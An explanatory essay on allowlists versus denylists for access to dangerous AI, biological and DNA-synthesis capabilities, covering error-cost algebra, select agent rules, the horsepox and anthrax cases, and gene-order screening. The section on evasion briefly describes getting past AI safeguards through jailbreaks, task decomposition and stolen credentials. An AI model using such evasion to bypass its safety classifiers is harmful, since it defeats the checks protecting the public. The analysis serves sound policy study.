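# Allowlists and denylists for access to dangerous AI capabilities

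## What the two kinds of list are and how to compare them

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use, though some uses are blocked, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of approved organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

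A denylist permits everything except the users, uses or items it names, and an allowlist refuses everything except those it names. (Older writing calls them blacklists and whitelists.) Governments and companies used both long before AI, for example to control dangerous pathogens and exports. Anthropic uses a denylist for Fable 5 and an allowlist for Mythos 5, and has kept this arrangement for its current pair of models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), all users get Fable, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos.

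The two kinds of list differ only in their default, which is how they treat a case that nobody has listed. If nobody at the company has heard of a freelance security tester, an allowlist keeps her out until someone adds her name, while a denylist lets her in until someone does. The choice matters because the people drawing up the lists don't know every user and every use in advance. If they did, either kind of list could produce exactly the same admissions.

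They don't know partly because these abilities are dual-use, meaning they have both legitimate and harmful uses. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question is mundane, but it is also one step towards modifying a virus to evade the immune system, and its wording doesn't show which purpose the person has.

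A company can screen requests, the people who make them, or both. Denylists of uses usually rely on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as belonging to a forbidden category. Allowlists of users usually rely on know-your-customer checks, which verify a customer's identity, affiliation and purpose before the company serves them.

### What a list can name

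Either kind of list can name users, uses or items. Most of the everyday examples in the table come from *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, Bruce Schneier's half of a 2011 debate with Marcus Ranum, a fellow computer security specialist. The website and firewall examples come from Ranum's earlier essay, *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005).

| The list names | Allowlist | Denylist |
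|---|---|---|
| Users | People with a key to the office; organisations approved for Mythos 5 | Gamblers in a casino's black book; passengers on the no-fly list |
| Uses | A website that answers only requests matching a complete list of well-formed addresses | A firewall that shuts off a few named services; the subjects blocked in Fable 5 |
| Items | Apps that Apple has approved for the iPhone | Files that an antivirus program recognises as malicious |

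Few real regimes fit in one cell. Passport control, an example Schneier takes from Ranum, is a mixture. Officers wave some travellers through, arrest others, and give everyone in between "some amount of fussing". The Fable and Mythos pair is also a mixture, because the denylist of uses applies to everyone except the users on the allowlist.

Wybitul's proposal puts an allowlist inside a denylist. Most subjects are open to everyone, but for a few sensitive categories the system refuses by default and gives access only to people who have passed a check, which gets stricter as the risk rises. In the proposal's pathogen biology example, basic knowledge requires no check, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity (which costs under two dollars per user), and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

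There are also responses between allowing and refusing a request. *Navigating Dual-Use* (2024), a guide to refusal policy from the AI security company Irregular, includes allowing a request under monitoring, allowing it after verification, and refusing it while continuing to monitor the user. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, break access down by which group gets it, which part of a model they can use, and how they can use it. An organisation can therefore be on the allowlist for chatting with a model but not for retraining it on new data. When people call a whole regime "an allowlist", they usually mean that it denies access by default to the capability that people worry about most.

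### The case for allowlists in computer security

Computer security specialists have long preferred allowlists. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for machines that many people share. One, which they credit to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is "fail-safe defaults": "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion."

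Their first reason was that the designers of any large system will have thought too little about some of the objects in it, and it is safer to give nobody access to those. Their second was that bugs are usually found sooner in a mechanism that grants permission than in one that excludes people. A bug in the first kind tends to refuse someone who should have had access, and that person complains, so the administrators find it quickly. A bug in the second kind tends to let someone in, which nobody complains about, so the hole can stay open for years.

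Thirty years later Ranum made the same case more bluntly. The top two dumb ideas in Ranum's essay are "default permit", letting everything through unless someone has forbidden it, and "enumerating badness", trying to list every bad thing in the world. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate programs on it, so Ranum argued for tracking those 30 and letting nothing else run. Ranum sees an arms race as the sign of a denylist, because defenders must learn of each new attack before it reaches them. The website in the table comes from Ranum's work on an e-banking project. The client had wanted to divert known attacks, and Ranum persuaded them to divert everything that did not match the list of proper requests.

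Schneier replied in 2011 that the right list depends on how many people are supposed to get in. An office gives keys to the few people it admits, while a casino or supermarket lets in nearly everyone and keeps a list of people it has banned. General-purpose computers mostly used denylists, because people run such varied software that limiting them to a fixed set of programs makes little sense outside places like hotel lobbies. Schneier still expected allowlists to spread, and pointed to the iPhone, whose buyers did not seem to mind being limited to approved apps.

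### Where the analogy breaks down

Ranum could list 30 good programs because they were Ranum's own. The developer of an AI model has no such list. People with a legitimate use for vulnerability research include staff at large software firms, volunteers who maintain open-source code, students, and the only technician at a water utility. There are many such people and the developer doesn't know most of them, so the count that made an allowlist look sensible for Ranum no longer favours one.

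Refusing a person's request is also less safe than refusing to run a program. A computer that declines to run an unknown program usually just annoys the user, but if a model declines to help a hospital's security team find a flaw, someone else could still find it. According to Irregular's guide, refusing legitimate security work weakens defensive capabilities and hurts the provider's business.

Saltzer and Schroeder's point about mistakes also weakens, because their wrongly refused user was a colleague down the corridor who could phone to report the mistake. This problem seems to me too familiar to dismiss.

 

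Wrongly refusing a stranger can go as unnoticed as wrongly admitting one. A stranger left off an allowlist may never apply, and if she applies and is refused, the people who run the list learn little about what she would have done with the access.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Does it Matter if It's Black or White(listing)?* quotes Jennifer Gilburg, a marketing director at the chipmaker Intel, on an allowlist scheme that would keep computers off the internet until someone had established that they were trustworthy. Gilburg expected online shops to oppose it because they would rather accept an occasional fraudulent order than turn away a good one. That makes sense for a shop as long as fraud stays occasional, because the loss from one bad order is limited. The same policy would not suit a laboratory that stores smallpox, where one wrong admission could do far more harm. For cases in between, the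 choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often it happens.

### Comparing the cost of errors

Any list will produce false positives, which are legitimate users or requests that it blocks, and false negatives, which are harmful ones that it lets through. Irregular advises accepting that every policy will produce both and weighing them against each other explicitly. This can be done with simple algebra.

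Take everyone who would like to use some capability, and let p be the share of them who intend harm. A given list admits a share m of those people and refuses a share f of the legitimate ones. Let H be the average harm done by each misuser admitted, and B the average benefit lost with each legitimate user refused. The expected loss per would-be user is then

p × m × H + (1 − p) × f × B

Write A for the allowlist and D for the denylist. The allowlist does better when its total loss is smaller, which rearranges to

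p(mD − mA)H > (1 − p)(fA − fD)B

On the left is the extra harm that the allowlist prevents, and on the right the extra benefit that it throws away.

The comparison can be lopsided, as in this invented example. Suppose a million people want access and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, intend harm. The denylist lets through 5% of these misusers and wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate users. The allowlist lets through only 0.5% of the misusers but leaves out 95% of legitimate users. The results are as follows.

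| Invented example, per million would-be users | Denylist | Allowlist | Allowlist with better vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers admitted, out of 100 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate users refused, out of 999,900 | 19,998 | 949,905 | 299,970 |
| The allowlist wins if H exceeds B by a factor of | – | about 207,000 | about 62,000 |

The allowlist keeps out 4.5 more misusers on average than the denylist and turns away about 930,000 more legitimate users. It is better than the denylist only if one misuser does more than about 207,000 times as much harm as one legitimate user does good. In the last column, the allowlist's operators vet more people without admitting more misusers, which cuts the share of legitimate users left out from 95% to 30% and lowers the threshold to about 62,000.

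Suppose that access is worth $100 to the average legitimate user. The first allowlist is then better than the denylist if the average admitted misuser would cause more than about $21 million of damage, and the better-vetted one is better above about $6 million. Most would-be criminals would cause far less damage than that, but rare disasters can greatly raise the average, H. If one admitted misuser in a thousand caused $50 billion of damage and the rest caused none, H would be $50 million, and both allowlists would be better than the denylist. The same calculation can therefore favour a denylist for ordinary hacking help and an allowlist for work on pandemic viruses.

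The result is about as sensitive to the other inputs. If 1 user in 1,000 meant harm instead of 1 in 10,000, the first threshold would fall to roughly 21,000. If a better classifier cut the denylist's leakage from 5% to 1%, the threshold would rise to nearly 1.9 million, because the allowlist would have so little harm left to prevent. Nobody has good measurements of p or H for AI models, so the formula can't show which list is better. It is more useful for finding out which number two people disagree about.

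B should be the average benefit lost by the people the list refuses, who are not a random sample. For example, an allowlist that starts with the makers of the world's most widely used software may capture much of the defensive benefit with a few dozen names. A refused user who can use a weaker model instead also loses less than the full value of access.

The share refused, f, depends heavily on how much the list covers. Wybitul considers a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens, and estimates that only 0.85% of queries to a general-purpose model would meet any friction. For comparison, he cites a wrongful refusal rate of around 0.5% of queries for one existing set of safety classifiers. An allowlist around one subject can therefore place little burden on the general public, even though it places a heavy one on the biologists who send most of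 the affected queries. An allowlist around an entire model would burden the public much more.

### When the same capability is available elsewhere

H is the harm a misuser does because they were admitted. If they could do the same damage with another model, refusing them prevents no harm. The most important substitutes are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run beyond the developer's control. Kembery and colleagues stress that such a release can't be undone, because copies spread worldwide, and that one poor decision anywhere creates a risk everywhere for as long as the copies exist.

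If four in five of the misusers whom a list turns away switch to an equally capable model outside the regime, the harm avoided falls to a fifth, and the threshold in the first invented example rises from about 207,000 to about a million. Legitimate users can switch as well, which lowers B. If both groups switched equally readily, the ratio would stay the same, but the choice between lists would matter less. The case for an allowlist weakens when attackers switch faster than defenders, and there is some reason to expect that. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that a regulated hospital or utility needs staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it in without disrupting operations, which takes time. Criminals have fewer such requirements to meet before they switch.

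Ee and Kraprayoon say past trends suggest that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by about eight months. If so, restricting a frontier model only delays wider access to its capabilities. The delay can still be very valuable in cybersecurity, because defenders can fix flaws before attackers have comparable tools. If nobody uses the time to fix flaws, the restriction mostly postpones the harm. Ee and Kraprayoon also note that the delay slows the spread of useful tools, reduces outside scrutiny of what developers claim about their models, and sharply divides organisations that have access from those that don't.

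### Novelty, evasion and false positives

The formula uses fixed error rates, but the actual rates change as models improve and people adapt to the rules. Three tests show this for any particular list.

The lists differ in how they handle novelty, meaning a capability, technique or user that nobody foresaw when the list was written. A denylist lets the new thing through until someone notices it and adds it, whereas an allowlist of uses blocks it. An allowlist of users keeps new people out but does not stop someone already on the list from finding a new and dangerous use.

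The lists can also be compared by how hard they are to evade. An attacker can try to get around a denylist of uses by changing the request, either with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail, or by breaking a forbidden task into innocent pieces. Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, a program that looks for open entrances to a computer, which can be built from a counting script and some code that connects to a given port. Under an allowlist of users, rewording the request doesn't help an outsider, who needs real or stolen credentials or help from an insider. Those are usually harder to get, but an allowlist also makes every approved organisation a target, and one stolen account may lead to more damage because approved users face fewer safeguards.

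A comparison of false positives should consider who is refused, whether they find out why, and how long it takes them to get the decision changed, as well as how many refusals there are. A tester who rewords a question and gets an answer a minute later is only inconvenienced. Wybitul concedes that requiring certificates would shut out legitimate researchers in countries where no authority issues them, and suggests manual approval as a stopgap. Such errors affect the same people every time, so the overall rate can be low even when some people are completely excluded.

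The choice of who draws up the list affects how the harm of refusing legitimate users is weighed against the harm of admitting misusers. A developer loses revenue with each customer it refuses, while strangers bear most of the harm from a misuser it admits. A government will be blamed for an attack it failed to prevent, but seldom for a discovery that was never made because it refused someone access. The two could honestly apply the same formula and arrive at different lists. Whoever runs the list may also have interests unrelated to safety. Schneier thought that Apple and other manufacturers ran their allowlists primarily to control the software market, and promoted them partly as a security measure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the question of who may have access to frontier AI models as moving out of open politics and into national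 security, where outsiders have far less chance to see the list or challenge it.

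## Dangerous pathogens: registered laboratories and listed experiments

The United States has used both kinds of list for dangerous biology for more than a decade. The Federal Select Agent Program controls which laboratories and people may hold certain pathogens and toxins, and works mainly as an allowlist. A separate series of policies controls which experiments the government will fund. These policies began in 2012 with a short denylist, which the White House replaced with a definition in 2026.

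### How the Select Agent Program works

The program starts from a list of roughly sixty "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, livestock or crops. Anthrax, Ebola and smallpox are on it. When deciding whether to list an agent, the health secretary must consider, under the U.S. Code, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether drugs and vaccines work against it. The agriculture secretary keeps a similar list for threats to animals and plants.

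An institution that wants to work with a listed agent has to register with one of the two bodies that run the program, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the agriculture department's inspection service, APHIS. It appoints a responsible official, who names everyone who will have access. Each person needs a security risk assessment from the FBI. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out the steps. CDC or APHIS issues each person an identifying number. The person fills in a form, the responsible official checks and signs it, and the institution sends it to the FBI with two fingerprint cards. FBI analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other databases and decide whether the applicant is a "restricted person". They pass the result to CDC or APHIS, which grants or denies access.

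Congress defined restricted persons in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. They include fugitives, unlawful drug users, people convicted of or indicted for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, people whom a court has committed to a mental institution, and most citizens of countries that the US designates as sponsors of terrorism. According to CDC guidance from 2004, the assessment also screens for agents of foreign powers and people with links to terrorist or violent organisations. An approval now lasts three years, down from five in 2004.

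For the most dangerous agents, which the program calls Tier 1, the institution must also assess each person's suitability itself. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* exempts people whose duties never give them access to the agent, if an approved colleague escorts them.

The design uses a list of items to determine when an allowlist of people applies. The government must approve both the laboratory and the scientist before the scientist can handle a listed virus, but neither approval is required for an unlisted virus, however dangerous it may be.

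The allowlist also contains a denylist. The FBI checks whether an applicant belongs to a barred category, and leaves the employer to judge whether the applicant has a good reason to work with anthrax, for example. In its 2024 annual report, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 230 registered institutions and 8,902 people with active assessments, and it denied access to 18 people that year. The 8,902 include people approved in earlier years, so these figures don't give a refusal rate, but refusals are clearly rare. Much of the filtering happens earlier, because applicants need a registered institution to submit their names to the FBI. A few exclusions are also blunt. For example, a vaccine researcher can be barred because of her nationality, whatever her record.

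Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, and the program neither suspended nor revoked any registration. Laboratories filed 273 reports of possible releases, none of which led to illness or spread outside the laboratory. They reported no thefts and nine losses. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the program traced the other eight losses to faulty record-keeping.

The law requires a review of the list every two years, but changes can take much longer. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* describes the latest revision, published in December 2024, as the end of a process that included public notices in 2020 and 2024. The revision removed five agents and moved Nipah virus to Tier 1. The first SARS coronavirus caused worldwide alarm in 2003, but the government did not add it to the list until 2012.

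### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The program controls who holds a pathogen, but a registered laboratory might still use one in an experiment that makes it more dangerous. In 2011 two research teams caused an uproar by adapting H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The government responded in March 2012 with a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results somebody could readily misuse.

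The policy had two lists, and a project needed review only if it appeared on both. One named 15 agents, including H5N1, Ebola and the smallpox viruses. The other named seven kinds of result:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. defeating immunity or a vaccine
3. making it resist treatment or evade detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it infects
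6. making a population more susceptible to it
7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent from the list of 15

A match triggered a review and a plan to reduce the risk, and did not automatically stop the work.

At first, federal agencies did the checking. In September 2014 the government gave universities and other funded institutions the same duty, starting a year later. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found only a handful that met the criteria, so the burden was light. It was also easy to predict, because a biologist whose virus was not among the 15 could find that out in a minute.

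### Horsepox

The weakness of such a short list became obvious when a Canadian team recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe may no longer exist in nature. David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, and colleagues assembled the virus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. Tonix, an American drug company, paid about $100,000 for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. The team published its paper in *PLOS ONE* in January 2018.

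Horsepox isn't known to be a serious threat to people, but critics were worried about the related smallpox virus, which killed about three in ten people who caught it before vaccination eradicated the disease. The only known stocks of smallpox are in two guarded laboratories, one in the US and one in Russia. If a small team could recreate horsepox from purchased DNA, guarding those stocks might no longer be enough.

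The American lists included smallpox but not horsepox. Horsepox was not a select agent, so an American laboratory could have held it without registering. It was also not one of the 15 agents. The last item on the list of seven experiments applied only to those agents, so it did not cover the horsepox experiment, which otherwise seems to match it exactly. The work also fell outside the policy because it took place in Canada and because it was privately funded.

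Leaving horsepox off the lists was reasonable under the law's criteria, which concern what an agent does to its victims. The danger was that making this harmless organism showed people how to make a dangerous one. A list of dangerous organisms does not cover that risk, so adding horsepox would have done little to fix the problem. The reviewers who did consider the problem had no list to work from. Evans had consulted Canadian authorities beforehand, though a World Health Organization committee later noted that those authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. *PLOS ONE*'s dual-use committee examined the paper and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

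### From lists to definitions

By then the US government had begun to use definitions as well. Guidance from 2017 called for special review of work expected to produce any pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. In May 2024 the government combined lists and definitions in one policy with two categories. Category 1 still relied on a list of agents, but a much longer one that included every select agent. Category 2 was a catch-all clause, a rule that covers unlisted cases by their purpose or effect. It applied to any pathogen if scientists could reasonably expect the work to create or enhance a pandemic threat.

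Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter oversight, gave the 2024 policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. The policy also covered extinct pathogens, but only those with pandemic potential, so it would probably not have covered horsepox either.

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that institutions had already drawn up plans to comply with the 2024 policy. The National Institutes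 of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, withdrew its instructions for following that policy. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced the terminations and suspensions that the order required. The replacement was months late, and in September Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy.

The U.S. Government released its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) in July 2026. The policy describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It keeps the seven experimental results listed in 2012, in the same order, but drops the list of agents and applies to any microorganism or biological toxin that can harm people, animals or plants.

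| Version | What brought a project under the rules | What happened if the agent was on no list |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 policies | One of 15 agents and one of seven results | Nothing |
| 2017 guidance | A likely highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen | Special review if the project fitted the description |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents with listed results, or any pathogen made into a pandemic threat | Review only under the pandemic clause |
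| May 2025 order | One of seven results, with possible significant consequences for society | Suspension of federal funding |
| July 2026 policy | The same seven results and a similar test of consequences | A funding ban, or independent review in less clear cases |

The 2026 policy bans federal funding for a project that seeks or achieves one of the seven results, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". If a project could potentially lead to such a result, an independent review body must confirm that it falls outside the ban before an agency can fund it. Whether a project is banned or reviewed therefore depends on a judgement about probability. The policy counts a result as "potential" if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they consider it possible but highly unlikely.

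The horsepox experiment would be much more likely to be covered under this wording. The seventh result now includes any extinct agent, and the definition of harmful consequences includes "an information hazard", which fairly describes what worried people about the Alberta experiment. But the ban is still tied to federal funding. A university that receives such funding must report privately funded work of this kind, while a purely private laboratory is only strongly encouraged to apply similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take further legislation.

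Because the rules also cover unlisted agents, researchers have to work out for themselves whether their experiments are covered. Each lead scientist must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definitions, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose their current grants and up to five years of eligibility for new ones, which gives cautious scientists a strong reason to flag or drop harmless projects.

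The suspensions since 2025 give some idea of what a broad definition covers. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, they affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Some of the paused work was on antibodies. Huxiu also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, as saying that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, is quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* as saying that this one's possible implementations "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

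The White House's new policy also keeps one denylist. Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions and individuals of concern, and officials must publish and update a list of them. A list works better than a definition here because a grant officer can look up a name.

The 2026 policy is now in force, but agencies have yet to work out much of the detail. The policy called for the review body by mid-October 2026 and guidance to institutions by mid-November, and it gives institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The flagged projects have generally been paused since 2025, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps them on hold until NIH has its own requirements in place.

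*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more predictable mixture of general descriptions and examples for biological data that developers could use to train AI models. Each restricted tier has a general description of what the data could teach a model, followed by examples of the data types. The vast majority of biological data falls outside these tiers and stays open. The paper also proposes technical documents to turn the descriptions into objective classifications, and it would lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. A similar system for experiments would give a tuberculosis researcher worked examples to check a proposal against, though somebody would still need to keep the examples up to date.

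### The anthrax letters

Lists of approved people, unlike lists of organisms, can fail when someone on the list misuses their access. In September and October 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland and had authorised access to the bacterium. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

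The scientific evidence in that case is weaker than the FBI first presented it. Investigators had matched genetic variants in the mailed spores to a flask that Ivins was responsible for. In 2011 a National Research Council committee, which the FBI had asked to review the science, found the evidence consistent with a link to the flask but concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee did not consider whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI also relied on other evidence, such as his unusual late hours alone in the laboratory.

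The lesson for allowlists only partly depends on whether Ivins sent the letters. They contained the Ames strain, which a fairly small number of laboratories kept for research, so the attacker most likely worked in one of them or got material from someone who did. If so, an allowlist would have kept out nearly everyone, but the few people it admitted would have included the attacker.

Most of the present program didn't exist when the letters were sent, so it can't fairly be blamed for them. In 1996, after a white supremacist named Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail, Congress passed a law regulating shipments of listed agents between laboratories. The law did not apply to a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any. The FBI assessments began in 2003, largely because of the letters.

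The checks didn't stop Ivins either. He kept his access for several years after they started. A panel of behavioural experts who studied his psychiatric records after his death concluded that his history should have disqualified him from such work. The FBI's database search was unlikely to find that history, because ordinary psychiatric treatment leaves no court order. The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents, introduced in 2012, are meant to close this gap by requiring institutions to keep monitoring people after granting them access, which a one-off check against barred categories can't do. It is much less clear whether they would catch a careful insider. The program recorded no thefts in 2024, but that doesn't settle the question, because pathogens can be grown and counting vials is therefore a poor way to keep track of them.

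Some material also never enters the system. On at least 100 occasions since 2003, officials have learned that a facility held select agents it was not registered to hold. In 2014, scientists clearing out a storeroom on the NIH campus found vials of smallpox virus dating from the 1950s. Nobody had set out to evade the rules, but an allowlist triggered by an item works only if somebody knows the item is there.

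### What the rules cost researchers

The best-known attempt to measure how much the laws of 2001 and 2002 hindered research is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in *PNAS*. They counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that isn't a select agent, as a comparison. If the laws had simply driven scientists away, the number of anthrax and Ebola papers should have fallen.

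Research on both agents grew after 2002. More people published, newcomers kept arriving, and more institutions worked together. The research did not become concentrated in a few dominant laboratories, as some had feared it would. But authors left the field faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research, and collaboration with foreign scientists declined in one part of anthrax research. The largest change was in output per dollar. Dias and colleagues estimated that each million dollars of US funding produced between half and a fifth as many papers as before, a twofold to fivefold rise in the cost of select agent research.

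The earlier formula for comparing lists leaves out this kind of loss. It counts the legitimate users an allowlist refuses, but Dias and colleagues mostly measured people who had been admitted and then had to deal with the paperwork, locks and inspections. An allowlist with a very low refusal rate can still cause a large loss if everyone on it works at half speed.

The estimate probably overstates the rules' effect, though. After the letters, Congress raised NIH's biodefence budget from tens of millions of dollars a year to more than a billion. Much of that money went into secure buildings and into developing drugs and vaccines, neither of which produces many papers, and research that does produce them can take years to appear. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable increase in funding, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the security rules from the effect of the rapid rise in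 spending. Papers are also a crude measure of benefit, since one good vaccine may be worth more than hundreds of them.

The study counted papers, so it could not measure what researchers might have learned from cultures that were destroyed. Iowa State University, for example, destroyed its collection of anthrax cultures in October 2001, before the new laws, because it did not want the burden of guarding them.

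The 2024 revision of the list could provide a cleaner test. Three of the five agents it removed are species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people, and all three were among the agents that laboratories most often registered with CDC. APHIS (2024) predicted that removing the regulatory barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics". The change took effect in January 2025 without a budget increase on the scale of the one in 2002. If the rules were the main reason for the lost output, *Brucella* researchers should publish more per dollar over the next few years, while those working on agents still on the list should not.

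## DNA orders: screening the sequence and the customer

The Canadian team that recreated horsepox ordered its DNA from a company, as biologists routinely do. A customer sends a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide, and the company builds the molecule and mails it. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and medicines. But someone could also use it to get around the Select Agent Program, because the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are public. Scientists in New York State demonstrated the problem in 2002, when they made infectious poliovirus without starting from any live virus.

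Many suppliers therefore screen both the order and the customer. The sequence check is a denylist of items, in which software flags "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and lets everything else through. The customer check is a step towards an allowlist of users. Careful suppliers confirm every customer's identity, but they usually ask whether a customer has a legitimate use for the DNA only when the software has flagged a sequence.

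### One order, step by step

Suppose a university vaccine researcher orders a gene from a listed virus. Her supplier belongs to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the procedure that IGSC members have agreed to follow.

The researcher provides her institution, address, phone number and email, and the company checks her name against government databases. Software compares the sequence she ordered with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and with at least one large public collection of known sequences. It also compares the protein the DNA would produce with known proteins, because different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

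If the software found nothing worrying, the company would make the DNA and ship it. In this case the software finds a match, so a human expert reviews the order and can accept it, investigate the customer further, or reject it. The company independently verifies the researcher and asks what she plans to do with the gene. Warning signs in the US government's guidance include a project that doesn't fit the customer's job and an unusual method of payment. A company that can't resolve its doubts is supposed to contact the FBI.

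IGSC members have promised to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to "*bona fide*" laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes and industry. The researcher's order is therefore approved largely because she belongs to a university. A scientist without an institution would find it harder to get approval, although the 2010 US guidance suggested that companies could vet such people through references. The health department, which wrote that guidance, rejected a proposal to let refused customers appeal, because companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons. Refused customers, honest or not, can still try another supplier.

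The department also rejected some commenters' suggestion of a full allowlist of approved customers. Officials thought it impractical because companies would have to share their customer lists and someone would have to update the combined list too often. Respondents to a 2020 consultation again asked for such a list, along with a list of banned people, both maintained by the government.

### Why a match is often harmless

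Dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, including genes they need to stay alive. The usual test flags an order if the "best match" for its sequence comes from a listed organism. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 US framework did not count a sequence as one of concern if an identical one occurred in an unregulated organism.

Even DNA found only in a dangerous virus may be harmless by itself. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. The story rightly embarrassed the industry, because nobody had checked the customer properly. But the piece contained only 78 of the genome's about 185,000 nucleotides, and the reporter had consulted scientists to make sure it posed as little danger as possible.

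Lawmakers can also go wrong by relying on sequence similarity. A 2004 US law made it a crime to synthesise smallpox without authorisation, and defined smallpox to include viruses with more than 85% of its gene sequence. That definition arguably covered vaccinia, the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, so DNA companies worried that filling an innocent order might help someone commit a serious crime.

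Harmless matches are expensive because people have to review them. Suppose a company receives a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software flags that one and 1% of the others. Reviewers then have to examine about 10,000 orders to find one attacker, which costs about $500,000 at $50 a review. That may be worth paying if the attacker was after a pandemic virus, but the company pays for the reviews while everybody else gets the benefit.

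In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, tried to avoid this cost by proposing to compare orders automatically, without human analysis, with a preselected list of worrying sequences that they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics considered it less effective than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies dropped the plan within months. DNA has since become much cheaper to make, but expert review has not. Respondents to the 2020 consultation said that screening therefore took up a markedly larger share of the cost of short sequences, and that there was a shortage of people qualified to do the reviews.

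### Listing names or functions

A sequence may be dangerous even if it matches nothing on the list. Software that checked only for regulated pathogens would not have flagged the horsepox order. The alternative is to list sequences by what they do, such as producing a toxin or helping a microbe cause disease.

A US advisory board suggested exploring this in 2006. Four years later the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would make an organism dangerous. The 2010 guidance therefore used only the names on existing government lists. There was also a legal argument for this, because it seemed odd to restrict DNA from a microbe when no law restricted the microbe itself.

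In 2023 the health department extended its guidance to any sequence that contributes to toxicity or disease, even if it doesn't come from a regulated organism. The department acknowledged that a full database of such sequences might not exist. In the final version of the 2024 framework, officials also used function to shorten the list. According to Epstein and colleagues, a gene from a regulated organism counted only if scientists knew that it contributed to disease or toxicity.

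A list of functions can therefore reduce both kinds of error, by dropping harmless genes from listed organisms and adding harmful genes from unlisted ones. That depends on knowing what each gene does, which is unknown for many genes. The funding rules for risky experiments can leave hard cases to a review committee, but a DNA supplier handles too many orders for that, so somebody has to turn the definition into a database or an algorithm that the software can use.

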